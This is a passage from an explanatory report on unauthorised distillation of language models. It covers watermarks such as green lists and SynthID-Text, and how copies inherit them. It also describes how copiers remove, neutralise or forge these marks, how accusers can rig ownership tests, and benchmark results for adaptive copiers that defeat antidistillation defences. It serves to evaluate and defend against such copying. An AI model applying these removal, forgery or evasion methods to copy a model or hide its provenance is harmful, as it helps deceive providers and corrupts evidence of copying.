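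That advantage is smallest in mathematics and programming, where copying is most valuable. Copiers' scripts in these fields already discard wrong answers, so a subtle error in the result rarely reaches the copied model. An honest customer is less likely to run such a check and may use the faulty program. Changes to the reasoning, like those of Savani and colleagues, are more likely to pass these checks and do less harm to the customer.

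Secrecy also makes a detector's mistakes more harmful, and most flags can be mistakes when copiers are rare. Wrongly flagged customers would get bad answers for as long as the flag lasted, without being told. If the provider notified them, many would complain, and it would learn where its detector goes wrong.

Even when a detector correctly flags an account for copying, altered answers may first harm other people who read them, such as a reseller's ordinary customers, the owner of a stolen key or people whose requests the copier has forwarded.

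Visible fallback or refusal is therefore the better response to an automatic flag. The case for secret alteration is stronger when a person has reviewed the evidence, the account clearly belongs to a copier and the traffic contains no one else's requests. A provider that secretly alters answers should record each one, so that it can tell the customer which to throw away if the accusation is wrong.

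## Proving that a model was copied and acting on the proof

A provider can also hide a pattern, called a provenance signal or watermark, in the wording of its answers and later check whether a rival's model has picked it up. This doesn't stop anyone from copying, but it can show whether the rival trained on the answers, which account logs can't.

### A watermark in numbers

The best-known watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, splits the vocabulary in two before the model chooses each token. A secret key and the last few tokens together determine which tokens go on a "green list", for example a quarter of the vocabulary. The software then adds a bias δ to the logits of the green tokens. If they had a total probability of g before, they now have

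g · e^δ / (g · e^δ + 1 − g)

With g at 25%, a bias of 1 raises the green tokens' total probability to 48%. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) used a bias of 3 in its experiments, which raises the probability to 87%. The bias has much less effect where only one continuation makes sense, such as the last digit of a sum. If the green tokens have a total probability of 0.1% there, a bias of 1 raises it only to about 0.3%.

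The green list changes from token to token, so a reader doesn't see any word appearing suspiciously often. Someone with the key can recreate every list and count the green tokens. If G of N tokens are green and the lists contain a share γ of the vocabulary, the usual measure is

z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

Suppose a provider tests a rival's model and finds 2,700 green tokens among 10,000, when about 2,500 would be expected by chance. Then z = 200 / 43.3 = 4.6, and the p-value, the probability that a model never trained on marked text would produce a count at least this high, is about two in a million. The same share of green tokens in a sample of 1,000 would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is too weak to prove copying.

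The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the rival is innocent, not the probability that the rival is innocent. A provider that tests 200 models that are not copies, and makes an accusation whenever the p-value is below 0.01, will make two false accusations on average.

### How a copy inherits the mark

A copy learns to predict the next token in the source model's answers, so it also learns some of the preference for green tokens. Sander and colleagues call a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in models trained on marked text. Each short sequence of tokens has its own green list, and the copy learns only the lists for sequences it saw in training. Counting green tokens in arbitrary text from the copy therefore mostly measures noise.

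The researchers look for the trace where it should be strongest. If the suspect model's weights are public, they run marked text through it and check whether the tokens it predicts next are green. If the model is available only through an API, they send it prompts like those that produced the marked text and check only the tokens that follow sequences common in that text.

To test this, they had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked ones. The table gives a share of marked training data at which the test worked, with the p-value:

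| Access to the suspect model | Provider has kept the copier's answers | Provider doesn't know which answers the copier used |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% marked, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |
| API only | 1% marked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |

Records help even when the provider has only a rough idea of which accounts belonged to the copier. With 5% of the data marked and access to the weights, the p-value was still around 10⁻⁶ when the copier's answers made up 0.1% of the text the provider had kept. A provider that promises zero data retention gives up this advantage.

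Testing through an API took about 10,000 queries, and the rival might well mistake them for an attempt to copy its own model.

The prompts contain marked text, so a model that repeats phrases from them will produce green tokens even if it never trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of tokens only once and ignore sequences that already appeared in the prompt. Without these rules, the API test gave models that hadn't trained on marked text an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would have looked like overwhelming proof of copying. With them, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give.

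The provider also has to decide how many preceding tokens determine each list. In one set of tests through an API, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often in the training data, so the copy has less chance to learn the lists they determine.

Further training weakens the trace. After Sander and colleagues trained a copy further on human-written text, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models can lose a learned watermark when trained on normal text. A company that trains its copy for months after distillation might erase much more of the trace than that short second round did.

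### Marks designed for copies

An ordinary watermark reaches the copy as a side effect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose tokens specifically to teach the copy the mark. They adapt antidistillation sampling, but use the proxy model to find tokens likely to make a copy favour the green list instead of tokens likely to make it worse. The score added for token v is

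Δ(v) = q(v) · (green(v) − L)

where q(v) is the proxy's probability for the token, green(v) is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and L is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. Xu and colleagues need only one run of the proxy per token instead of two, because they assume that training affects all the logits about equally and independently.

Suppose the proxy gives three tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If only the second is green, L is 0.24 and the scores are −0.16, +0.18 and −0.02. If only the third is green, the scores are −0.06, −0.02 and +0.08. An ordinary watermark would give the green token the same boost in both cases. The new method gives an unlikely token a smaller boost, which does less damage to the text.

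The test afterwards uses a simple upper limit on the p-value:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of positions tested and g is the average probability that the suspect model gives to green tokens. If the lists contain half the vocabulary and g is 52% over 10,000 positions, p is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003.

On school mathematics problems, with the source model equally accurate under both methods, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark 0.09. This is an improvement, but 0.01 is still weak support for a public accusation. Stronger settings give clearer results but make the source model much less accurate. In a test where only part of the training data was marked, its accuracy fell to 52% with the new method and 47% with the ordinary one.

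Xu and colleagues expect a provider to mark only the answers it sends to suspected copiers, so that ordinary customers still get full-quality answers. The copier's training data will then contain fewer marked answers, which weakens the test. Neither method worked well when the share of marked answers was very low.

Other researchers put the signal elsewhere. GINSEW (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2023) makes the probabilities of a group of tokens rise and fall in a secret regular pattern, and its detector looks for that pattern in the suspect model. Sander and colleagues object that it gives no reliable p-value, so its user cannot tell how often it would wrongly flag a model as a copy. ReasMark (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a watermark for reasoning text. Ma and colleagues found that their method of rewriting reasoning traces can also embed a watermark, which they detected in copies with essentially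 no false alarms.

Under common test conditions, such signals often failed to survive training, according to Liu, Zhao and colleagues.

### Tests that need no mark

A provider that did not mark its answers can still test whether a suspect model was derived from its own. DuFFin, a lineage test from 2026, asks the suspect model a set of diagnostic questions and measures how closely its answers agree with the source model's. The test can be used on models that already exist and does not change customers' answers.

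But models can resemble each other without having been copied. Models that different companies train on the same websites and textbooks will make some of the same mistakes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that DuFFin did not consistently score copies above unrelated models, so it isn't reliable enough to support an accusation.

A provider could also test whether the suspect model has memorised particular answers, for example by checking whether it assigns them unusually high probability. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, this worked only when the tester had the suspect model's weights and knew exactly which answers it had trained on, and a provider rarely has both.

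### Washing the mark out

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested three ways for a copier to get rid of a watermark. (Pan did the work as an intern at Zhipu, one of the companies that Anthropic later accused of distillation. The paper presents the results as a reason to build better defences.)

The simplest way to remove the watermark is to have another model paraphrase the answers before training on them. A more targeted method first works out which tokens the watermark favors. The copier trains a model on the marked answers and compares its predictions before and after training, averaged over many passages that end in the same token, such as "the". Because what the model learned about the subject varies between passages, averaging mostly cancels it out and leaves the preference for green tokens. The copier then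 paraphrases the answers with a bias against green tokens.

In the third method, neutralisation, the copier trains on the unaltered marked answers, works out the watermark in the same way and subtracts it from the copy's logits whenever the copy generates text.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 answers from GLM-4-9B, a Chinese open model. They tried green-list watermarks and SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini's chatbots. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens and uses a secret function to choose among them. The table shows results for watermarks that depend on one preceding token, measured on 30,000 tokens of text from the copy. Ability is the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers. The Llama model scored 2.64 before this training.

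| Copier's method | Green list: p-value | Green list: ability | SynthID-Text: p-value | SynthID-Text: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.24 |
| Paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 0.015 | 3.05 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 2.84 |
| Neutralisation | 0.012 | 4.02 | 0.044 | 4.12 |

Removing the watermark before training also removed much of the copier's gain in ability. With the green-list watermark, ordinary paraphrasing kept only 56% of the gain and still left strong evidence of copying. Targeted paraphrasing removed the evidence but kept only 22% of the gain.

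Neutralisation kept all of it but seems to have left a faint trace of this green-list watermark, although Pan and colleagues conclude that it removes the watermark thoroughly. In their results, the p-value fell from 0.099 at 10,000 tokens to 0.034 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000, as one would expect if a trace remained. If the trend continued, 300,000 tokens would bring it below one in a billion. Neutralisation also works only while the copier controls the software that runs the copy. If the copier publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the subtraction and test it for the watermark.

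Copiers may not need any of these methods if they collect answers from several providers, as the US agencies allege that Chinese companies did. When the researchers trained a copy on equal numbers of answers watermarked with two opposite green lists, the p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28. Opposite lists are an extreme case, but detection also became harder with randomly chosen keys as the number of sources grew, while the copy's ability stayed about the same.

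A watermark that works well on text may not carry over to a copy of the model. When SynthID-Text depended on two preceding tokens instead of one, researchers found no trace of it, even in a million tokens of the copy's output.

### How a positive test can mislead

Even a sound test shows only that the suspect model learned from marked text, not how the developer got that text. People post chatbots' answers online, and DeepSeek says it picked up some of OpenAI's that way. Sander and colleagues point out that workers hired to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT to write them. If a provider marks all of its models' output, any model trained on recent web pages may eventually test positive.

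A provider can reduce this problem by using a separate key for each group of suspected accounts. If a rival's model shows a mark that only one group received, the rival is much less likely to have picked it up from the web by accident. Someone could still have posted that group's answers or sold them to the rival.

Watermarks can also be forged. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) works out a watermark without the secret key, much as Pan and colleagues do, but adds it to another model's logits instead of subtracting it. A detector set to wrongly accept 1% of unmarked text accepted 84% to 89% of SynthID-Text forgeries, compared with 97% to 98% of genuine marked text. When the forger imitated a green-list watermark from a different family of models, the detector accepted 43% to 55% of the forgeries.

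This matters for accusations of copying because someone could put forged text on the web or sell it as training data. A company's model trained on that text might then test positive even if the company had never used the provider's API. An and colleagues did not test whether forged marks pass into a model trained on them, but they should do so in the same way as real ones.

The accuser may be dishonest too. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies ownership tests for image classifiers. In a typical test, the owner registers a set of images that the owner's model labels in unusual ways. If a rival's model later gives the same labels, a judge concludes that the rival copied the owner's model.

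The researchers showed how an accuser could make independently trained models look like copies. They altered images slightly so that their own model and several independently trained ones got them wrong, then registered the altered images. Other models tended to make the same mistakes and so looked like copies. The attack worked even though the accuser had to register the images before the rival's model existed. It succeeded against all six ownership tests they tried, when the threshold for calling a model a copy was midway between the scores of independently trained and copied models. In one test, Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, scored 68.4% against a threshold of 42.4%, although Amazon had copied nothing. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the extra models.

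*FIT-Print* (2025) describes similar false claims and proposes a fingerprint designed to resist them. The attacks in both papers rely on small changes to an input that fool many models at once. The experiments by Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not include language models.

An accuser can rig a watermark test in simpler ways. One who tries a million keys on an innocent model can expect one of them to give a p-value of about one in a million. One who picks the green tokens by hand can fill the list with common words, which every model uses often. To prevent both, the provider should generate the key by a fixed random procedure and deposit a timestamped, tamper-proof record of it before the alleged copying. An independent examiner should then test the suspect model and, for comparison, unrelated models and versions of the suspect model that predate the marked answers. If the comparison models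 also test positive, the test is faulty.

### What the terms of use forbid

Before a provider can act on proof that a company trained on its answers, it has to show that this was forbidden. The clauses that Pan and colleagues quoted in 2025 differed in how far they reached:

| Terms | What they forbade |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Developing competing products or services, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence" models |
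| Meta's licence for Llama 2 | Using the model or its output to improve any other large language model |

If a shop used a chatbot's answers to train a small program that sorts customer complaints, OpenAI's clause would allow it, because the shop doesn't compete with OpenAI. Meta's would too, because the program is not a large language model. Whether Anthropic's would allow it depends on whether the word "including" covers all training or only training for a competing product. A university that trained a language model on the answers purely for research would break Meta's rule, even though it would compete with nobody.

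Under a broad clause, the provider doesn't have to prove that the copier's model competes with its own, but ordinary customers are less sure what they may do. Anthropic appears to have chosen a broad clause, since its usage policy, as KIberblick describes it, is not limited to competing models. Providers revise their terms, so a claim depends on the terms in force when the copier collected the answers.

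Terms of use bind only the people who accept them, and a company that buys saved conversations from a proxy service may have no agreement with the provider. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but calls the purchase of other people's conversations an "elusive vector". With such purchases, a contract claim would be weakest and a watermark would be most useful technically.

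### Which legal claims fit the evidence

A contract claim is the most natural one against a copier who opened accounts. Anthropic's February accusations included violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this as an alleged violation of "corporate law", but the statement it quotes alleges only a breach of Anthropic's own rules. Account logs may be enough to prove that someone used a false identity or evaded a regional ban. The provider must still connect the accounts to the company it wants to sue, and a watermark test can help by showing that the company's model was trained on the answers those accounts received.

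Copyright looks less promising. Sander and colleagues note that imitation raises the question of whether the copy is a derivative work of the original model. But the experts who criticised the charges against Kimi K3 argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. If they are right, proving that the copier used the provider's answers would not help, even with a p-value of 10⁻³⁰, because the provider would not own those answers.

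Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. A model's ordinary answers fit that description badly, because the provider sells them to anyone with an account. The model's hidden reasoning fits better, because the provider encrypts it and a copier has to get around that protection. A provider that leaves this reasoning easy to extract may therefore weaken its trade secret claim as well as its technical defences.

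Laws against computer misuse concern how the copier gained access, so the provider may not need to prove that the copier trained a model on the answers. The case is clearest against someone who used stolen API keys and less clear against a customer who signed up honestly, paid and then used the answers in a forbidden way.

Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax when Lichtenberg's article appeared on 24 February. It had cut off the access points it knew of and, like OpenAI later in the year, was pressing the US government for tighter export controls. One advantage of political pressure over a lawsuit is that Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to hand their logs to an opponent. Another is that export controls can affect a whole industry without proof about any particular model, though this means they can also hurt companies that copied nothing.

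### The charge of hypocrisy

After Anthropic's February accusations, many people pointed out that AI companies had trained their own models on other people's work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement came to around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Lichtenberg also mentions a case over collecting Reddit posts, and notes that US companies defend their data collection as fair use while demanding action against foreign rivals who copy them.

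Anthropic replies that distillation itself is a "widely used and legitimate training method", but that it objects to fake accounts, violations of its terms and evasion of its regional ban. Copying a model through an API does differ from training on authors' work, because a copier who opens an account accepts rules against copying, while most of those authors never had a chance to set any.

But that difference doesn't entirely favour Anthropic. The authors were also complaining about how it had got their books, and they were less able to protect themselves than a company that controls its own API. A consistent rule would let developers learn only from material they obtained honestly, which would exclude both pirated books and answers collected through fake accounts. Anthropic's past conduct therefore doesn't excuse the copiers, but it does make it harder for Anthropic, or any company that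 relies on fair use, to argue that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself.

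## Testing whether a defence holds

A defence against distillation can look strong because the test was easy. Most published tests assume a copier who asks each question once, trains on the answers unchanged and then stops. Real copiers have reasons to do more, and several defences perform much worse against copiers who do. A provider needs a harder test before it relies on a defence, especially if the defence makes answers worse for paying customers.

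### What a sound test measures

The tester collects answers to the same questions with the defence on and with it off, then trains a fresh copy on each set. Both copies start from the same model and get the same number of queries and the same training. The tester also scores the starting model, which makes it possible to calculate how much of the copier's gain the defence removed:

share of gain removed = (unprotected copy − protected copy) / (unprotected copy − starting model)

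The same two scores for copied models can represent a large or small share of the gain from copying, depending on the score before training, as in Anthropic's comparison of full traces with summaries.

The tester should score capability and fidelity separately, and repeat the training several times because results vary between runs. This variation adds to the standard error from the choice of questions, which is about 2 percentage points on a 500-question test.

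The other half of the test is the harm to honest users. Ma and colleagues call a defence successful only if it meets two conditions:

- the copy's accuracy falls by more than a chosen margin δ;
- the source model's accuracy falls by no more than a small limit ε.

The tester should also record slower answers, reasoning that is hard to follow and wrongly blocked requests.

The result also depends on what the attacker can do. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by the number of queries, the number of different questions and the API features available. It sets no limit on work done on the attacker's own computers, since the provider can't restrict it. Queries and questions need separate counts because an attacker with 5,000 good questions and 20,000 queries can ask each question four times and keep the best answer.

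Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling, a defence favouring tokens that make a copy trained on them less accurate. They used the original models and 5,231 school mathematics questions. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these passages before training the copy significantly raised its accuracy and required no extra queries or knowledge of the defence.

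### Copiers who adapt

*The Distillation Game* treats the problem as a contest between a provider and a copier. Let v(x, y) be the amount that training on answer y to question x would improve the copy. The provider starts with an original model O and releases an altered version R. The copier then decides how much weight to give each answer in training, which results in a weighted distribution W. The provider wants to minimise the average value of v under W, and the copier wants to maximise it:

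min over R, max over W, of the average of v(x, y)

R has to stay close to O, or customers would get bad answers. W has to stay close to R, because the copier can use only the answers it received. For a given v, the best choice for each side has a simple form:

R(y) ∝ O(y) · exp(−λ · v(x, y))

W(y) ∝ R(y) · exp(η · v(x, y))

A larger λ means a stronger defence, and a larger η means a more selective copier. Suppose a question has three equally likely answers with values v of 1, 0 and −1. At λ = 1, the provider gives them with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, so the most useful answer becomes rare. A copier with η = 1 exactly reverses this, so each answer again counts for a third of the training. In practice, the copier has to estimate v, and it can't give weight to a useful answer it never received.

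The researchers tested this with the models that Savani and colleagues had used for antidistillation sampling. They also tried a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which mixes the source model's token probabilities with those of a small proxy model. The ordinary copy trained on all the answers equally, while the adaptive copy gave more weight to those it estimated to be useful:

| Test | Defence | Source model's accuracy | Ordinary copy | Adaptive copy | Time to generate answers |
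|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling seemed to lower the copier's score by 23 points. With the adaptive copier, the drop was about 5 points, roughly the same as the source model's own drop. A stronger copier might recover more of the lost score, because this one only reweighted the answers it already had and could not submit new questions.

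Measuring the harm to users also changed the comparison. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how easily a reader could check each step of the reasoning, and Product-of-Experts scored much higher than antidistillation sampling. A person who rated 30 of the same traces without knowing their origin largely agreed with Claude.

A copier can also keep training after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tests antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the source model's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. At the two lower strengths, copies trained on the protected answers were worse at first than a copy trained on unprotected answers, but reinforcement learning brought them almost level with it. They also ended up better than a model that had reinforcement learning without any copied answers, so the protected answers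 had still helped the copier. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the source model lost too much accuracy for any provider to sell it.

The same happened with summaries of hidden reasoning. The researchers trained small copies using either the summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini return or the models' full traces. The two kinds of copy performed about equally well after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI found that full traces kept their advantage after a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's test covered coding and defensive security, while the other used mathematics and copies with at most 3 billion parameters. Until someone tests large models with extensive reinforcement learning, a provider shouldn't assume that the advantage of full traces lasts.

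### Counting the harm to honest users

*DistillGuard* has separate measures for protection and harm. The first divides the copy's score with the defence by its score without it, and the second is the fraction of the source model's own score that the defence destroys. Its author, Bo Jiang, used the open model Qwen3-14B as the source and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 answers. The table shows four of the nine settings:

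| Defence | Copy: mathematics | Copy: programming | Source model's loss: mathematics | Source model's loss: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% | 12% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% | 1% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% | 0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% | 7% |

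Paraphrasing hurt customers without affecting the copier. Giving wrong answers mainly affected the copy's performance in open-ended conversation, where its score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

The test of removing the reasoning was probably faulty, although this looks like the one defence that worked, at least in mathematics. Jiang removed the reasoning from answers the source model had already completed, which should have left the final results as accurate as before, but the source model's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Most likely, the removal often deleted or garbled the result too, so the copy trained on many useless answers.

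Jiang doesn't give the starting model's scores either. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, reported that the starting model scored 75.5% on the full MATH test, from which Jiang's 500 questions come. The prompts may differ, but the unprotected copy's 67.8% suggests that copying made the model worse at mathematics, which would leave no gain for a defence to remove.

Jiang points out other limits. The two models belong to the same family, which may make copying easier, and the copier did not try to get round the defences.

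### A benchmark of six attacks and ten defences

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues is the broadest comparison so far. It covers six ways of copying a model, ten defences and two ways of rewriting answers before training on them. Most tests used 1,000 queries.

To compare the attacks, the researchers copied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, starting each copy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured capability as average accuracy on six public tests, and fidelity as how similar the copy's text was to the source model's on 3,000 other prompts. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones in the same answer.

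| Attack | How it trains the copy | Capability | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | On answers to a fixed set of questions | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.12 |
| SODA | To prefer the source model's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.12 |
| Model Leeching | On the parsed answers alone | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.06 |
| QEDKS | On answers to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.12 |
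| LoRD | By comparing its own attempts with the source model's answers | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.19 |
| GAD | Against a second model that tries to tell the two apart | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.56 |

The benchmark doesn't report the copy's capability score before training, but the gain from training was probably small. SeqKD's copy scored 60.7% with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. If training on the answers had improved the copy much, a hundred times as many should have raised its score.

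The benchmark's tests of defences do include the starting model for comparison. For these tests, the researchers switched to copying Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the smaller model gave the same answer as the larger one on 27.8% of 508 multiple-choice questions. After training, the figure was 25.2% with SeqKD, 25.4% with SODA and 46.7% with QEDKS. By this measure, only QEDKS brought the smaller model closer to the larger one.

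**Altered answers.** The researchers tested three defences that alter answers, but against only three of the six attacks. The table gives the copy's average accuracy:

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had an effect of more than about 1 point. Even that effect is hard to interpret, because the benchmark doesn't measure how much the defences harmed the source model's own answers. The results may also vary from run to run, since unprotected SeqKD copies of the Llama model made with 1,000 queries scored 61.1% in one part of the benchmark and 58.3% in another. This 2.8-point difference is larger than the effect of most of the defences.

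The query detectors examined batches of 50 queries. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS's generated questions. MMD flagged none of SeqKD's 20 batches and SEAT flagged one, which is unsurprising because 80% of SeqKD's question pool came from real users' conversations with chatbots. PRADA flagged one SeqKD batch and no QEDKS batches.

MMD might have done better with larger batches, as it did in its original test with 1,500 queries. The false-positive rates are nearly meaningless because they rest on four batches of normal traffic. PRADA's 25% means it wrongly flagged one batch. MMD and SEAT flagged none, but a detector that wrongly flags half of all normal batches would also flag none out of four about 6% of the time.

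**Watermarks and lineage tests.** The hidden signals mostly failed to survive training. Xu and colleagues' fingerprint left almost no evidence in any copy, and GINSEW's scores were close to zero with or without the mark. The result for Sander and colleagues' green-list watermark was more worrying, because the p-value was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for a QEDKS copy trained on marked answers and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for one trained on unmarked answers. Without the unmarked copy for comparison, a tester would have taken the first p-value as very strong evidence of copying and reported that the watermark worked.

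The benchmark was a hard test for this watermark. The watermark's green lists depended on four tokens of context, a setting at which Sander and colleagues had also found little evidence. The copies were also trained on 1,000 answers, rather than the 100,000 that Sander and colleagues used. The failure therefore doesn't show that a watermark would disappear from a campaign with millions of answers.

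DuFFin, which tests whether one model descends from another, did worse than guessing. It ranked the copy above an unrelated model in only 2 of 12 pairings.

The researchers also rewrote marked answers before training copies on them, either with a paraphrasing model or by translating them into French and back. Copies trained on the original marked answers scored between 56% and 60%. Paraphrasing left scores at 56% to 57%, while back-translation cut them to between 49% and 51%. Both methods also made the copies much less faithful. In these tests, back-translation harmed the copies without benefiting the copier, because the strongest watermark evidence before rewriting was a p-value of 0.31, which left no usable evidence to remove.

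The benchmark is most useful for showing that a defence can work against one attack and fail against another. It is weak evidence of how a defence would hold up in a real campaign, because the models are open, the tests include no production traffic, and 1,000 queries is far fewer than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

In a June 2026 position paper, *Benchmarking Unauthorized Distillation Should Be Attack-Defense Co-Evaluation Under API Constraints*, Kurmanji and colleagues propose a fuller design, though they have not run it. According to Liu, Zhao and colleagues, it would separately test how a copier chooses questions, how much the copier learns from a fixed set of answers, whether the provider detects the copier, and what happens when the provider intervenes. Connecting the four results would help, because a copier who asks ordinary questions to avoid detection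 may also learn less from the answers.

### Reading a claim that copying fell

When a provider announces that copying fell by some percentage, these questions help to establish what the number means:

1. What did the provider count? It might be stolen tokens, successful attempts, banned accounts or the ability of a copy. OpenAI reports on resistance to reasoning extraction and on enforcement against campaigns, and neither shows how good a copy the remaining answers could produce.
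2. What is the percentage a share of? If a copy's score falls from 70% to 63%, that is a 10% fall. If the starting model scored 60%, the defence removed 70% of the gain.
3. Did the attackers know about the defence, and could they change their method after seeing it?
4. How many queries did they have, and did they continue with reinforcement learning?
5. Did the tester run the same test without the defence, and repeat both?
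6. What did honest users lose, on which tasks, and how many legitimate requests or accounts does the false-positive rate rest on?
7. Has anyone outside the company repeated the test?

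## Keeping fine-tuning available to customers

Fine-tuning lets a customer teach a hosted model tasks it doesn't learn well from instructions alone, such as sorting documents by a company's own rules. It is riskier for the provider than ordinary queries because training can also change the behaviour that protects the model from copying. By late 2026, customers could fine-tune only a few of the leading companies' strongest models, but they could fine-tune many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

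### From upload to private endpoint

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* divides the work into four steps: building a set of examples, uploading it, training the model and evaluating the result. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. According to OpenAI's reference page, the request that starts the job specifies the base model and the uploaded file, and can include training settings.

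The provider checks the file's format and screens it for content that breaks its rules before training. Some jobs stop at this stage, as in an October 2025 thread on OpenAI's community forum titled "Fine-tuning blocked: 'Unsafe training file'".

Training then adjusts either all the model's weights or a small set of added ones, called an adapter. In the most common kind of adapter, LoRA, the original matrix W stays fixed and the customer's examples train two thin matrices, B and A:

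W′ = W + B · A

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter adds only about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. The provider can therefore keep one copy of the large model and load a different adapter for each customer. Training all the weights can give better results on complex tasks, but the resulting model costs more to train and run.

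Google Cloud offers three ways to train Gemini:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitates hundreds or thousands of example answers.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of answers in which the customer prefers one to the other.
- Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only dozens to a few hundred prompts. The model tries several answers to each, and up to 16 scoring functions chosen by the customer rate them from −1 to 1.

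The provider usually keeps the fine-tuned model, even when only one customer can use it. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, it made a separate copy of the base model that only the customer could reach, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Google puts a tuned Gemini model behind an endpoint, or private address, in the customer's own project, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

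Customers can track training metrics, compare saved versions of the model and query the fine-tuned model, but they usually can't download the weights. An adapter is useless without its base model, but the provider still has a reason to withhold the adapter, because the sizes of its matrices, A and B, would reveal the model's internal dimensions, including the hidden dimension.

### What customers can still tune

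OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. It was due to retire some of these, such as GPT-4, in October 2026.

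Anthropic's position is easier to miss because it made no comparable announcement. In 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model customers could tune, and only in one region. But *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that AWS had classed the model as legacy in March, which rules out new jobs, and removed it from that region on 10 September. That appears to leave no Claude model that customers can tune.

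Google has been making more models available for fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, a month after announcing it for three older Flash and Flash Lite models. They list no tuning for Gemini 4.

| Company | What customers can tune in late 2026 | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
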